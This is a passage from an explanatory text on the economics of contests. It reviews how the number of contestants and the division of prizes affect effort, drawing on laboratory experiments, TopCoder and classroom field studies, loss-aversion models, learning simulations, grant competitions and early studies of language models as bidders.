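| $12 | $3.60 | $7.55 |
| $15 | $5.63 | $9.86 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 |

The curves cross at $8.48. Below that value, students should bid less in the large contest, and above it they should bid more, because the winners are easier to predict in a larger group.

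Total bids were higher in the large contest in 33 of the 45 rounds. The next table compares the size of the effect with the prediction.

| Student's value | Large-contest bids as a percentage of bids in pairs, predicted | Same, actual | Average change in bid from pair to large contest, predicted | Same, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $8.48 | 40% | 94% | −$0.36 | −$0.08 |
| Above $8.48 | 151% | 114% | +$2.74 | +$0.99 |

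Students with high values clearly bid more in the large contest, though the increase was only about a third of what theory predicts. The 8-cent difference for students with low values was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the prediction that more able contestants try harder in a larger contest, but it does not show that weaker ones try less. The predicted drop was only 36 cents, which is hard to detect when bids vary this much.

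A curve fitted to the differences between each student's two bids crosses zero at a value of $5.32, while theory predicts $8.48. Students with values between these two figures tended to bid more in the large contest than in the pair, although theory predicts they would bid less. On average, students bid above the equilibrium in both contests.

Having each student bid in both contests keeps differences between students out of the comparison, which helps with only 60 students. But they always bid in the two-person contest first, and some may have adjusted that bid a little rather than thinking afresh about the large contest. That would make the effect of size look smaller than it is. The 45 rounds also provide less evidence than 45 independent rounds would, because the same 20 students played every round in a session.

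Andreoni and Brownback also asked how well bids reveal ability, which matters to a teacher who sees students' work but not their talent. In equilibrium, abler students always bid more, so bids would rank students perfectly by ability in both contests. In the experiment, the abler of two randomly chosen students bid more about 77 percent of the time when students competed in pairs and 79 percent in the large contest. The difference is statistically significant but small.

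The large contest ranked students with middling values more accurately than pairs did. Among students with values from $5 to $15, it got 74 percent of comparisons right, compared with 70 percent for pairs. Among students with values below $10, it was less accurate, with 65 percent compared with 69 percent. This fits the predicted bid curves for the large contest, which rise steeply around the median and are almost flat far below it, where a small mistake is enough to reverse the order of two students.

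### Dropouts and workaholics

In *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations* (2010), Müller and Schotter tested Moldovanu and Sela's theory, in which contestants know only their own ability and effort rises smoothly with ability.

The subjects behaved much as the theory predicts in the aggregate, but not individually. Those with low ability made little or no effort, and those with high ability made more effort than predicted. Effort jumped sharply between the two groups instead of rising smoothly with ability.

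Average effort can hide such a break. In an invented example, theory predicts efforts of 10, 30 and 50 from a weak, a middling and a strong contestant, but their actual efforts are 0, 15 and 75. The average is 30 in both cases, so an organiser who looked only at the average would not notice that the weak contestant had given up.

The break also matters for prize design, because a second prize may bring back weak contestants who have dropped out altogether but can only make those already making some effort try a little harder. Müller and Schotter suggest that loss aversion explains the break, and later work has built this idea into the theory.

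### How loss aversion can make contestants drop out

Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, gives contestants the same kind of loss aversion as Ryvkin and Wu do, so a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise helps. Uncertainty itself is therefore unpleasant. With equal prizes of V, a contestant who wins with probability P has an expected payoff of

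V × P − cost of effort − L × V × P × (1 − P).

L measures loss aversion. For example, L is 1.5 if these feelings count as much as money and a loss hurts 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The last term is zero for a contestant who is sure to win or lose, and largest for one with an even chance of winning.

Contestants who are more likely to win than lose can therefore reduce the risk of disappointment by working harder, which makes winning nearly certain. Those who are more likely to lose can reduce it by working less and no longer expecting to win. The first group become the workaholics and the second become the dropouts.

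If L is above 1, some contestants do best to make no effort at all. Even if effort were free, the payoff would be negative for anyone whose chance of winning is below

1 − 1/L.

With L = 1.5, this threshold is one third. The share of contestants who drop out then depends on the number of contestants and prizes, whatever the distribution of ability:

| Contestants and equal prizes | Share who drop out if L = 1.5 |
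|---|---|
| 2 contestants, 1 prize | 33% |
| 3 contestants, 1 prize | 58% |
| 3 contestants, 2 prizes | 18% |
| 10 contestants, 1 prize | 89% |
| 20 contestants, 10 prizes | 45% |

Almost all of these contestants would make at least a small effort if they were not loss averse. Loss aversion makes most of them drop out as rivals are added for a single prize, because only the most able still have a one-in-three chance of winning. If the number of prizes grows so that half the contestants still win, no more than half drop out.

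Mermer's main example has three contestants, linear costs and a budget of 1. Each contestant's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. With L = 1.5, everyone with a cost above 0.71 drops out when there is a single prize, but only those with a cost above about 0.9 drop out when there are two equal prizes. The most able contestant makes an effort of 1.76 for the single prize, compared with 1.55 without loss aversion.

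The next table applies Mermer's formulas to total effort in the same example.

| Loss aversion, L | Total effort with 1 prize of 1 | Total effort with 2 prizes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Without loss aversion, a single prize brings 18 percent more effort than two. At L = 0.8, the two schemes bring almost equal effort, and at L = 1.5, two prizes bring 28 percent more than one. Mermer finds that a second prize is more likely to raise effort as the number of contestants grows, because weak and middling contestants then have even less chance of coming first. It is also more likely to do so when abilities are close together.

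Strong enough loss aversion can make a second prize worthwhile even when costs are concave, a condition that otherwise favours winner-take-all. In an example with five contestants and a cost proportional to √x, a single prize is still best when loss aversion is L = 0.8, but two equal prizes are better at L = 3.

### How well loss aversion fits the experiments

Loss aversion explains why effort splits into high and low, but in this example it also reduces total effort. With one prize, the reduction is about a quarter at L = 0.8 and nearly half at L = 1.5. Yet in most experiments with linear costs, including Müller and Schotter's, subjects have bid more than predicted. For loss aversion to fit these results, something else, such as enjoyment of winning, would have to raise the most able contestants' bids by much more than loss aversion lowers everyone else's.

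Weak contestants might also give up for the simpler reason that they have almost nothing to gain by taking part. In Mermer's example without loss aversion, a contestant with a cost of 0.9 makes a small effort and expects a profit of only 0.14 percent of the prize. Even a contestant of median ability expects only 2.4 percent. A student in a laboratory who doesn't bother to work out a bid therefore loses very little. This makes dropping out weak evidence for loss aversion, but excessive effort by the most able contestants is harder to explain without loss aversion or some other motive.

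Ryvkin and Wu's model uses the same measure of loss aversion but assumes equally strong contestants, so it can be applied to the contests that Allison and colleagues ran. The table shows its predictions for moderate loss aversion of 0.8.

| Contest | Mean bid without loss aversion | Mean bid if L = 0.8 | Actual mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 1 prize of 800 | 267 | 181 | 341 |
| 3 bidders, 2 prizes of 400 | 267 | 224 | 205 |
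| 6 bidders, 2 prizes of 800 | 267 | 202 | 354 |

Loss aversion could explain the low bids for two half-sized prizes, but it makes the high bids in the other two contests even harder to explain.

### Equal prizes for everyone but the last

Ryvkin and Wu recommend giving everyone but the last contestant the same prize, with a small consolation prize for last place if loss aversion is strong. With these prizes and loss aversion of 1.5, each contestant stays out less often as the number of contestants grows, from 17 percent of the time with two to 9 percent with three and 2 percent with ten. In Mermer's single-prize contests, the corresponding figures rise from 33 to 58 and then 89 percent. The two models differ in what contestants know about one another, but the results differ mainly because of the share of contestants who win the main prize. As the number of contestants grows from two to ten,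 that share rises from a half to nine tenths when only the last contestant misses out, and falls from a half to a tenth when only the first one wins.

In Allison and colleagues' contest with two half-sized prizes, two of the three bidders received equal prizes and the last received nothing, which happens to follow the basic version of Ryvkin and Wu's advice. Bids were in money, so costs were linear, the least favourable case in Ryvkin and Wu's model. In theory, an organiser who divides the prize this way loses nothing if bidders are not loss-averse, and gains if they are. In the laboratory, the organiser would have lost 40 percent of total bids.

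That loss would probably shrink with practice, because overbidding for a single prize tends to fade. But total bids are still about 35 percent lower with two prizes in the estimates of where bidding was heading. The case for equal prizes depends on convex costs, which this experiment did not have. A fairer test would have equally strong subjects choose how much effort to make, with each extra unit costing more than the last.

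## Classrooms, online contests and other field evidence

Field studies show how people compete for real grades, money and reputation, but they rarely control everything the theory depends on. Many record results instead of effort, and the people who enter a large contest may differ from those who enter a small one. A study in a California university course avoided most of these problems.

### Quizzes graded in groups of 10 and 100

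A Texas law gives students in the top 10 percent of their high school class automatic admission to the state's universities, whether the school has 9 students or 6,000. The share of winners is fixed, but a small class is more likely to be unusually strong or weak. Brownback (2018), in *A classroom experiment on effort allocation under relative grading*, tested how group size affects effort and concluded that all but the lowest-ability students put in more effort in larger groups. An earlier version, *A Field Experiment on Effort Allocation under Relative Grading* (Brownback, 2014), gives the details.

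Brownback gave about 580 economics students at the University of California, San Diego two online quizzes in each of five weeks. Each student was ranked in a group of 10 on one quiz and in a group of 100 on the other. In both, the top 70 percent earned 3 points and the rest earned 1, while students who skipped a quiz got none. The quizzes made up about 13 percent of the course grade. Group sizes were randomly assigned to the quizzes, and students knew the size before they started. Each quiz had a 30-minute limit, and Brownback measured effort by the time a student spent on it.

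The theory behind the experiment is the one for contestants who know only their own ability. With linear costs and uniform abilities, it predicts the following efforts, where a high grade is worth 1:

| Student's ability | Predicted effort in a group of 10 | Predicted effort in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| 30th percentile | 0.105 | 0.135 |
| 50th percentile | 0.248 | 0.300 |
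| 80th percentile | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Average of all students | 0.191 | 0.208 |

Students well below the 30th percentile should almost give up in the large group, because they can no longer hope for unusually weak rivals. Most of the others should work harder, and average effort should rise by about 9 percent. Brownback relies only on the direction of these changes, since their size depends on assumptions about costs and abilities.

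Students spent 46 seconds longer on the quiz with the larger group, an increase of just over 5 percent on an average of about 15 minutes. This figure is corrected for quiz order, because students tended to spend less time on the first quiz and took the 100-student quiz first in 55 percent of cases. Without the correction, the difference is 27 seconds. The extra time did not noticeably improve scores, but each quiz had only four questions, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

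The study compares each student's time on one quiz with the same student's time on the other, so a change in who took part cannot explain the result. The result is evidence against the model of equally strong contestants with convex costs, which predicts that effort falls when a contest grows but the share of winners stays the same.

The prediction for weak students was much less accurate. Brownback measured ability by grade average. Students below the 30th percentile were predicted to spend less time on average on the 100-student quiz, but they spent 44 seconds more. Everyone else spent 20 seconds more, though the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. Only students in about the bottom 2 percent, roughly 11 people, clearly tried harder in the small group, and that is too few to say much about weak students in general.

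One possible reason is that students misjudged their rank. Weaker students tend to avoid advanced economics courses, so someone who was average in earlier courses may be well below average in this one. Brownback estimates that a student who ignored this could believe they were at the 30th percentile when they were at the 10th. Such a student would wrongly expect to benefit from the larger group. Allowing for this mistake brings the predictions closer to the data but does not fully explain the results. Overconfidence would have a similar effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

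In the laboratory version by Andreoni and Brownback, strong contestants also bid more in the larger group, but weak ones bid slightly less, as theory predicts.

### More rivals in programming contests

In the classroom, the number of high grades grew with the size of the group, but on TopCoder, an online platform for programming contests, extra rivals compete for the same prizes. In its regular contests, members have 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divides several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, where they compete for rank. The points available for a problem start to fall as soon as a member opens it, and automated tests check each solution.

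Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 contests held between 2001 and 2007, counting each room's work on one problem as a contest. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 members. The number varied because entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some people who signed up did not appear. Members did not know the size of their room when they registered, so they could not choose a smaller one. The study compared rooms that worked on the same problem and controlled for members' skill ratings.

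| Score | Change for each added competitor |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −1.7 |
| Median | −1.7 |
| 75th percentile | −5.1 |
| 90th percentile | −9.4 |
| Average in the room | −4.6 |
| Best in the room | −0.9 |

The average score was about 283, so five more competitors lowered scores by about 8 percent. With a single prize and uniform private abilities, the all-pay model predicts that average effort falls by 22 percent as a contest grows from 15 contestants to 20. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because points are not proportional to effort and TopCoder's members compete for more than one prize. Only about a third of the contests offered cash. In the others, members competed for a better public rating, which some employers use to screen applicants, and scores fell by a similar amount.

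The change in the best score was too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues explain that a larger room reduces each member's incentive to work but also provides more attempts, one of which may be exceptionally good. An organiser who needs only the best solution may therefore lose nothing by admitting more people, even if each does slightly worse.

The balance depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and usually had a standard solution method. In one, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it would take to build an overhanging bridge, and 82 percent of the 264 solutions were correct. Other problems combined several fields. One about basketball strategy required geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

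| Type of problem | Change in average score for each added competitor | Change in best score for each added competitor |
|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should encourage open entry only when a problem is highly uncertain. The evidence that the best score falls with more entrants on standard problems is fairly strong. The evidence that it rises on the others is weaker, because an increase of 2.2 is small compared with the standard errors. It is also unclear how well the number of fields a problem combines measures its uncertainty. The top-rated member was somewhat less likely to win when there were more fields, but this difference was not statistically significant.

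### Different responses by skill

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied weak and strong programmers separately, using 755 TopCoder contests from 2005 to 2007 that offered cash for first and second place in each room. By then, TopCoder assigned members to rooms at random. The data cover 2,775 people, many of whom competed several times.

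The all-pay model with private abilities predicts that an extra rival hardly affects the weakest contestants, who make almost no effort anyway, while those in the middle try less and the most able try harder. Boudreau and colleagues estimated the response to an increase from 17 competitors to 19 without assuming this pattern, and their results matched it. The weakest competitors' scores did not noticeably change, those in the middle scored lower, and roughly the top 5 percent scored higher.

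This is compatible with the earlier finding that the highest percentiles of scores fell the most, because those percentiles rank scores rather than people. Many high scores come from members who are very good but not among the top 5 percent, and these members do worse in larger rooms.

The pattern also appeared in most other comparisons between room sizes, but not in those that started from 18 or 19 competitors, where the estimated effects were close to zero. Unlike in the model, members could see one another's skill ratings, so abilities were not really private. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the ratings were only a rough guide, because each problem called for different skills.

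They then fitted the all-pay model to the data, and it explained the scores about as well as the more flexible estimate. They had to infer how much members valued each place in the ranking, since reputation matters as well as cash. The estimates imply that members cared about finishing in the top ten, although only two places paid money. This is plausible, but inferring these values gives the model some freedom to fit the data, so the flexible estimate is the stronger evidence.

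The fitted model can predict what would happen if rooms grew from 14 competitors to 25:

| Prize money in each room | Change in average score | Change in highest predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | −41 | +386 |
| Grows in proportion to the number of competitors | +113 | +1,096 |

The average falls in the first row and rises in the second, so a shortage of prize money would explain the lower average in larger rooms. This agrees with the theory for private abilities, in which average effort rises if the budget keeps pace with the number of contestants. The last column gives the predicted score of the ablest possible competitor. Most rooms do not contain anyone that good, which helps explain why the best score in a typical room hardly changed in the earlier study. Room sizes in the data ranged from 15 to 20, and the predictions go well beyond that range.

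The company already separates stronger members from weaker ones. According to the fitted model, dividing the stronger group further would raise scores near the top of each new division, where members would have a better chance of a prize. Scores near the bottom would fall because members there would face less competition from below.

### Lower scores without lower effort

A contestant can score lower without trying less. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2012), in *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments*, also used TopCoder data, but looked at how long members worked on each problem, what risks they took and what mistakes they made. The data cover more than 4,000 programmers.

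Average scores again fell as rooms grew, and fell more when the additional rivals were superstars. The largest declines were among highly skilled members just below the top. These members showed no sign of working less or taking more risks, but they made more errors of logic. Boudreau and colleagues suggest a cognitive explanation, citing research showing that pressure can make people perform below their ability.

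If this is right, the all-pay model can correctly predict lower scores but give the wrong explanation for them. In the model, contestants in the middle score lower because they choose to make less effort, but many of them here seem to have tried as hard as before and made more mistakes. However, working time is an imperfect measure of effort, since someone can spend just as long on a problem while concentrating less.

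The evidence gave more support to the prediction for the strongest contestants. Excluding the superstars themselves, a small group of the very best contestants scored higher when they faced more superstars. There was some evidence that they tried harder, and they made no more errors than usual.

Professional darts provides a simpler test of how people respond to stronger and weaker rivals, because a player can see an opponent's score but cannot interfere with their throws. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020. The study shows how performance changes when the gap in ability widens, as it can when a much stronger rival joins a contest. It does not measure the effect of adding contestants, because every match had two.

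As the gap between the players grew, the weaker player did worse, which fits the all-pay model. But the stronger player did slightly better, even though contestants in a two-person all-pay contest with known strengths should make less effort against a weaker opponent. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may play worse under the pressure of a close match or may dread losing to a much weaker player. They also found that a head start helped the weaker player without making the stronger one do worse, which supports the idea of handicapping favourites instead of excluding them.

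### The N-effect

Boudreau and colleagues use the term "N-effect" for the fall in performance as the number of competitors rises. The psychologists Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor reported this effect in 2009, finding that average test scores were lower in places where more people took the test. This comparison cannot show that the number of people caused the difference, because those places may also differ in other ways.

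Garcia and Tor also ran experiments in which people finished a test faster when they believed they had fewer rivals, even though the share of winners was the same. They attribute this to social comparison, arguing that people care less about how they rank in a crowd than in a small group.

Mukherjee and Hogarth objected in 2010 that the chance of winning depends on the number of contestants even if the share of winners stays the same. When the top fifth win a prize, for example, someone better than 70 percent of people has about a 20 percent chance of winning in a group of 10, but only about a 1 percent chance in a group of 100. Someone better than 90 percent of people wins 77 percent of the time in the small group and almost always in the large one. Nearly four fifths of people have a better chance in the small group, so most of them might try harder there even if they don't care about social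 comparison.

The same argument may explain why the students in California behaved differently. When 70 percent of contestants win, about 70 percent of people have a better chance of winning in the larger group. Most of the students so had reason to work harder in the group of 100, and average effort was higher there. But the weak students also worked harder in the larger group, which the argument explains only if they overestimated their rank.

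However, if the top fifth win, abilities are uniformly distributed and effort costs are linear, the all-pay model predicts about 9 percent more effort on average in the group of 100 than in the smaller group. Most people try less, but the strongest try so much harder that they raise the average. This may not happen in a speed test, where the fastest people have little room to go faster. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling people their chance of winning and keeping it the same in both groups. If people still tried less in the larger group, their chance of winning could not be the reason.

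The prizes in the programming contests did not increase with the number of competitors, so each member was less likely to win in a larger contest. That alone could have lowered the average, so it is hard to tell from these contests whether social comparison also had an effect.

### Logo designers who stop trying

In commercial logo contests, a client describes what it wants, sets a prize and awards it to the design it likes best. Designers can submit several versions, and the client rates them during the contest. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, measured how much each new design differed from earlier ones. As competition increased, designers became more likely to try an original idea instead of adjusting one they had already submitted. When competition became very heavy, they stopped investing in new designs.

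Gross studied the intensity of competition, which depends on contestants' ratings as well as their number. One highly rated rival may therefore discourage a designer more than several weak ones. This resembles the all-pay contest with known strengths, in which adding a weak contestant changes nothing but adding a strong one can make others drop out. The designers had already entered, so the decline reflects less effort during the contest rather than a change in who entered.

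The move towards original designs is closer to the models in which contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. An untested idea may fail, but a designer who is already behind has little to lose by trying it. A model in which contestants choose only how hard to work does not fit this behaviour.

### Who enters

The programmers could not choose the size of their room, but in most open contests people decide whether to enter after seeing the prizes and perhaps their rivals. Average effort can then fall just because larger prizes attracted weaker contestants.

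Tracy Xiao Liu and co-authors (2014) ran an experiment on Taskcn, a Chinese website where people compete to complete tasks such as translations. Larger rewards brought more and better submissions, whereas larger prizes did not improve the answers in the Google Answers experiment that Ghosh and Kleinberg cite. The researchers also submitted a high-quality entry early in some of the Taskcn contests. Strong users were then less likely to enter, which lowered the quality of later submissions. The experiment did not vary the number of contestants directly, but it shows that one strong rival can change who takes part. A researcher who looked only at the quality of later entries might mistake the absence of strong users for a drop in effort.

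How an organiser divides the prize money also affects which contest people choose to enter. Azmat and Möller analyse this choice for equally strong contestants in *Competition amongst Contests*. Suppose three people must each choose between two all-pay contests, one with a single prize of 100 and the other with two prizes of 50. In the single-prize contest, an entrant can expect a profit only if nobody else enters. If the other two people choose at random, this happens a quarter of the time, so the expected profit is 25. In the two-prize contest, an entrant is sure of a prize if at most one other person enters, which happens three quarters of the time, so the expected profit is 37.5. This makes the two-prize contest more attractive.

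In this model, offering several equal prizes attracts many entrants, but a single prize still produces the most total effort, because the extra entrants do not make up for the weaker incentive. Azmat and Möller also find that steeper prizes are more likely to attract able contestants. A winner-take-all contest may therefore produce better results partly because more able people enter it.

The model predicts that organisers who want many entrants will give more of the budget to the winner when luck plays a larger part. Azmat and Möller test this with prizes in professional road races. Past performance predicts the winner of a 5-kilometre race 43 percent of the time, but the winner of a marathon only 20 percent of the time. From the 5-kilometre race to the marathon, the ratio of first prize to second prize rises by 4 percentage points, a small change in the predicted direction. The data show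 how organisers set prizes, not how runners respond to them. Marathon organisers may also offer a large first prize to attract a few famous runners, regardless of the role of luck.

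## Computer simulations of contests

Economists can solve a contest by hand only if it is fairly simple. The formula for ranked prizes works because a bid's chance of winning depends only on the share of rival bids it beats. If luck can change the ranking, the chance of winning also depends on how far apart the bids are, and the formula fails. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, explain that differences in contestants' attitudes to risk usually lead to equations that nobody can solve. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) points out that lottery contests between contestants who know only their own ability are also hard to analyse, because the chance of winning jumps when effort rises above zero.

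In such cases a computer can search for an equilibrium, or simulate bidders who learn from experience, as real contestants presumably do.

### Bidders who learn from past bids

Gemp and colleagues used a learning rule called fictitious play. In each round, a simulated bidder finds the bid with the highest expected payoff, assuming that its rivals will draw their bids from all the bids made so far. This bid is then added to the record for the next round. The prizes totalled 1, bids could take 1,001 values from 0 to 1, and the simulation ran for 100,000 rounds.

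If bidders responded only to the latest bid, their bids would cycle, because no set of fixed bids is an equilibrium. A record of all past bids averages over these cycles, so it can approach the mixed strategy that theory predicts. There is no general proof that it will do so in an all-pay contest, so Gemp and colleagues compared their simulated bids with the equilibrium in cases they could solve.

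One check compared wasted effort (total effort minus the highest effort) in contests with three bidders and no noise. Gemp and colleagues report the predicted waste for a single prize, and the formula for ranked prizes gives the other predictions.

| First prize | Second prize | Wasted effort, simulated | Wasted effort, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.491 | 0.49 |
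| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.40 |

### Searching for the best prizes

The organiser in this study values only the best entry, with diminishing returns. An entry of 0.1 or less is worth nothing, but an entry of 0.2 already brings 64 percent of the benefit of an entry of 1. The search for the best prizes has three steps:

1. Draw many ways of dividing the budget at random, simulate the bidding for each, and record the organiser's average benefit.
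2. Train a neural network on these results to predict the benefit of any division, including ones the simulation has not tried.
3. Start with a first prize of 0.9 and keep adjusting the prizes in the direction that raises the predicted benefit. The total stays at 1, prizes must fall with rank, and the last contestant gets nothing.

With three bidders and no noise, this search found almost exactly the same division as the theory. With four, the division it found was 0.77 for first place and 0.23 for second. A single prize would bring a higher best bid on average, but it would leave the organiser without a useful entry about 5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for two prizes.

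Gemp and colleagues then added random noise to each bid and ranked the results. They knew of no formula for the equilibrium in this case. With ten bidders, the search produced these prizes:

| Largest possible noise, up or down | First prize | Second prize | Third prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
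| 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the remaining 0.09 goes to fourth place. This is consistent with the finding that a single prize brings the most total effort when luck is light-tailed, because this organiser cares about the best entry and gains little from improving one that is already good.

The result for the highest noise level is less reliable than the others. Gemp and colleagues calculated how much one bidder could gain by abandoning the learned strategy, which would be nothing in an exact equilibrium. The gain was at most 0.002 without noise but 0.09 with the most noise. A gain of 0.09 is large, because ten bidders who share a budget of 1 win only 0.1 each on average, though Gemp and colleagues consider it relatively low because the noise covers a range of 0.12. The prizes in the last row may work well when bidders learn by fictitious play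 without being the best in equilibrium. Repeated searches also gave somewhat different answers.

### What the study shows about the number of bidders

Gemp and colleagues used three and four bidders to check and illustrate the method, and ten to show that it could handle a larger contest. They did not vary the number of bidders systematically, so their results do not show how effort responds to each added contestant.

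Without noise, the best first prize found by the search rises from 0.77 with four bidders to 1 with ten. This rise is weak evidence that larger contests favour winner-take-all, because the formula for ranked prizes implies that prizes of 0.77 and 0.23 are also slightly better than a single prize with ten bidders. They bring the organiser 78.6 percent of the maximum benefit, compared with 78.1 percent. The search apparently stopped at a division that was almost as good as the best one.

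If the prizes stay at 0.77 and 0.23, the same formula shows this organiser's expected benefit falling from 83 percent of the maximum with four bidders to 79 percent with ten, because the highest bid tends to fall.

### Other ways of learning

The choice of learning rule can change the result. Gemp and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which each bidder gradually becomes more likely to repeat bids that earned high payoffs. In three-bidder contests with a first prize of at least 0.8, these bidders came close to the equilibrium. With smaller first prizes, their bids departed from it and bunched at a few levels instead of spreading smoothly. Gemp and colleagues suggest that a cautious organiser could choose a large first prize, since the two learning rules then lead to similar bids.

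Learning seems more likely to work when contestants know only their own ability. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, studied "no-regret" algorithms, which in the long run do at least as well as any single fixed strategy would have. In their experiments, these algorithms generally converged in all-pay auctions between bidders whose values were drawn from the same distribution.

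Larger contests may take longer to settle. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) studies contestants who take turns choosing their best response to the others' current efforts. The number of steps identical contestants need to approach equilibrium grows almost in proportion to the size of the group, while the efforts of contestants who differ may cycle forever. People in a laboratory do not learn exactly this way, but an experiment with the same number of rounds for every group size could still observe larger groups at an earlier stage of learning.

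Bichler and colleagues used a no-regret algorithm to study what happens when only one of two bidders dislikes risk. Each bidder's value for the prize was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If both bidders are risk-neutral, each expects a profit of about 16.6. If one is mildly risk-averse, that bidder's expected profit is 16.5 and the risk-neutral rival's falls to 14.6. The risk-averse bidder also earned more than the others in contests with three bidders. They then let two firms choose how risk-averse their bidding software should be. In equilibrium, both firms choose risk-averse software for an all-pay auction, and bids are lower than in a single auction between risk-neutral bidders.

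Other simulations are meant to imitate people rather than find an equilibrium. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), simulated contestants adjust their effort step by step with limited, noisy information. Those far below the level they need to survive become discouraged, and effort splits into high and low, sometimes even among identical contestants. This split resembles the one between dropouts and workaholics in laboratory contests, although it can also arise in all-pay theory without discouragement.

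### Competing for research grants

Extra effort does not always help the organiser. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) study a funder that wants good research and uses proposals only to identify it. The time scientists spend on proposals is mostly taken from their research. Gross and Bergstrom calculate the equilibrium numerically for a very large number of scientists, a fixed share of whom receive grants. The share is lower when more scientists compete for the same number of grants.

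In the main example, project values range from 0.25 to 1, and low values are the most common. Writing a proposal of strength x takes effort equal to x² divided by the project's value, so good ideas are easier to write up. A third of this effort is not wasted, because writing helps scientists improve their ideas. Reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank the strong ones.

As the funded share falls from 45 to 15 percent, every scientist gets a smaller return on the time spent applying. The average grant supports a better project, but the waste per grant rises faster than the value of the research. Individual effort does not steadily rise or fall. A scientist whose project is better than 90 percent of the others may first work harder for a grant, then less hard as the chance of success shrinks.

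The trade-off is easiest to calculate if reviewers rank proposals perfectly. If a share p receives grants, only projects above a threshold value get one:

threshold = 1 − 0.75 × √p.

As in the earlier example of a very large contest, everyone above the threshold makes the same effort. Everyone below it stays out. A scientist with a project of value v wastes

threshold² / v.

The table applies these formulas to the main example.

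| Share funded | Average value per grant | Average waste per grant | Net gain per grant | Proposal strength, applicants | Proposal strength, average of all scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.05 |

Suppose three times as many scientists compete for the same grants, so the funded share falls from 45 to 15 percent. Total waste rises by 64 percent, while the total value of the funded research rises by only 21 percent. Those who still apply work harder, but average effort across all scientists falls by about half because most now don't apply.

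The outcome is worse if a grant also brings prestige or promotion, which motivates applicants but does nothing for science. If these private rewards are worth 0.25, the net gain per grant falls to 0.09 when 45 percent of applicants receive funding. When 15 percent do, it is −0.04, so science would be better off without the competition. Imperfect reviewing reduces the waste when grants are scarce, because the best applicants gain little from polishing a proposal that reviewers cannot tell from other strong ones.

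Gross and Bergstrom show that a lottery can also limit the waste. If 45 percent of scientists qualify for a lottery and a third of them win, the net gain per grant is 0.28, the same as in a competition that funds 45 percent outright. With perfect reviewing, the strength of each applicant's proposal falls from 0.87 to 0.35, but three times as many scientists apply. The funder gives up some quality, since the average value per grant falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

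Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate their numbers from data, so the exact values mean little. The model also leaves out the cost of reviewing and the chance to resubmit a rejected proposal. If competition for the grant determines effort, as in the model, a shorter application should not reduce it. They cite an example from 2014, when Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application and researchers spent more time on proposals.

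### Language models as bidders

Researchers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as cheap substitutes for human subjects. In a May 2026 review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo found no published comparison of language models and people in either all-pay auctions or Tullock's lottery contest. Teo lists 15 studies of other strategic games, in which the models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

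The closest evidence comes from other auctions. An early version of *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included some simulated all-pay auctions. The September 2026 version compares five models with human bidders in seven auction formats, none of them all-pay. Three of the models did poorly in much the same formats as people did, but their errors did not reliably match people's in size or direction. In a standard auction where only the winner pays, human bids differed from the equilibrium by about 25 percent on average, while those of GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, differed by less than 0.1 percent. Such a model would be useful for finding an equilibrium but not for explaining why people overbid.

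Language models may also bid below equilibrium in all-pay contests, whereas people in the laboratory usually bid above it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied games that include bidding for proportional shares of a resource, which resembles the lottery contest. Models that were told the game had several rounds and was not zero-sum tended to cooperate instead of moving towards equilibrium, which in an all-pay contest would mean low bids. The result depended on the model and the instructions.

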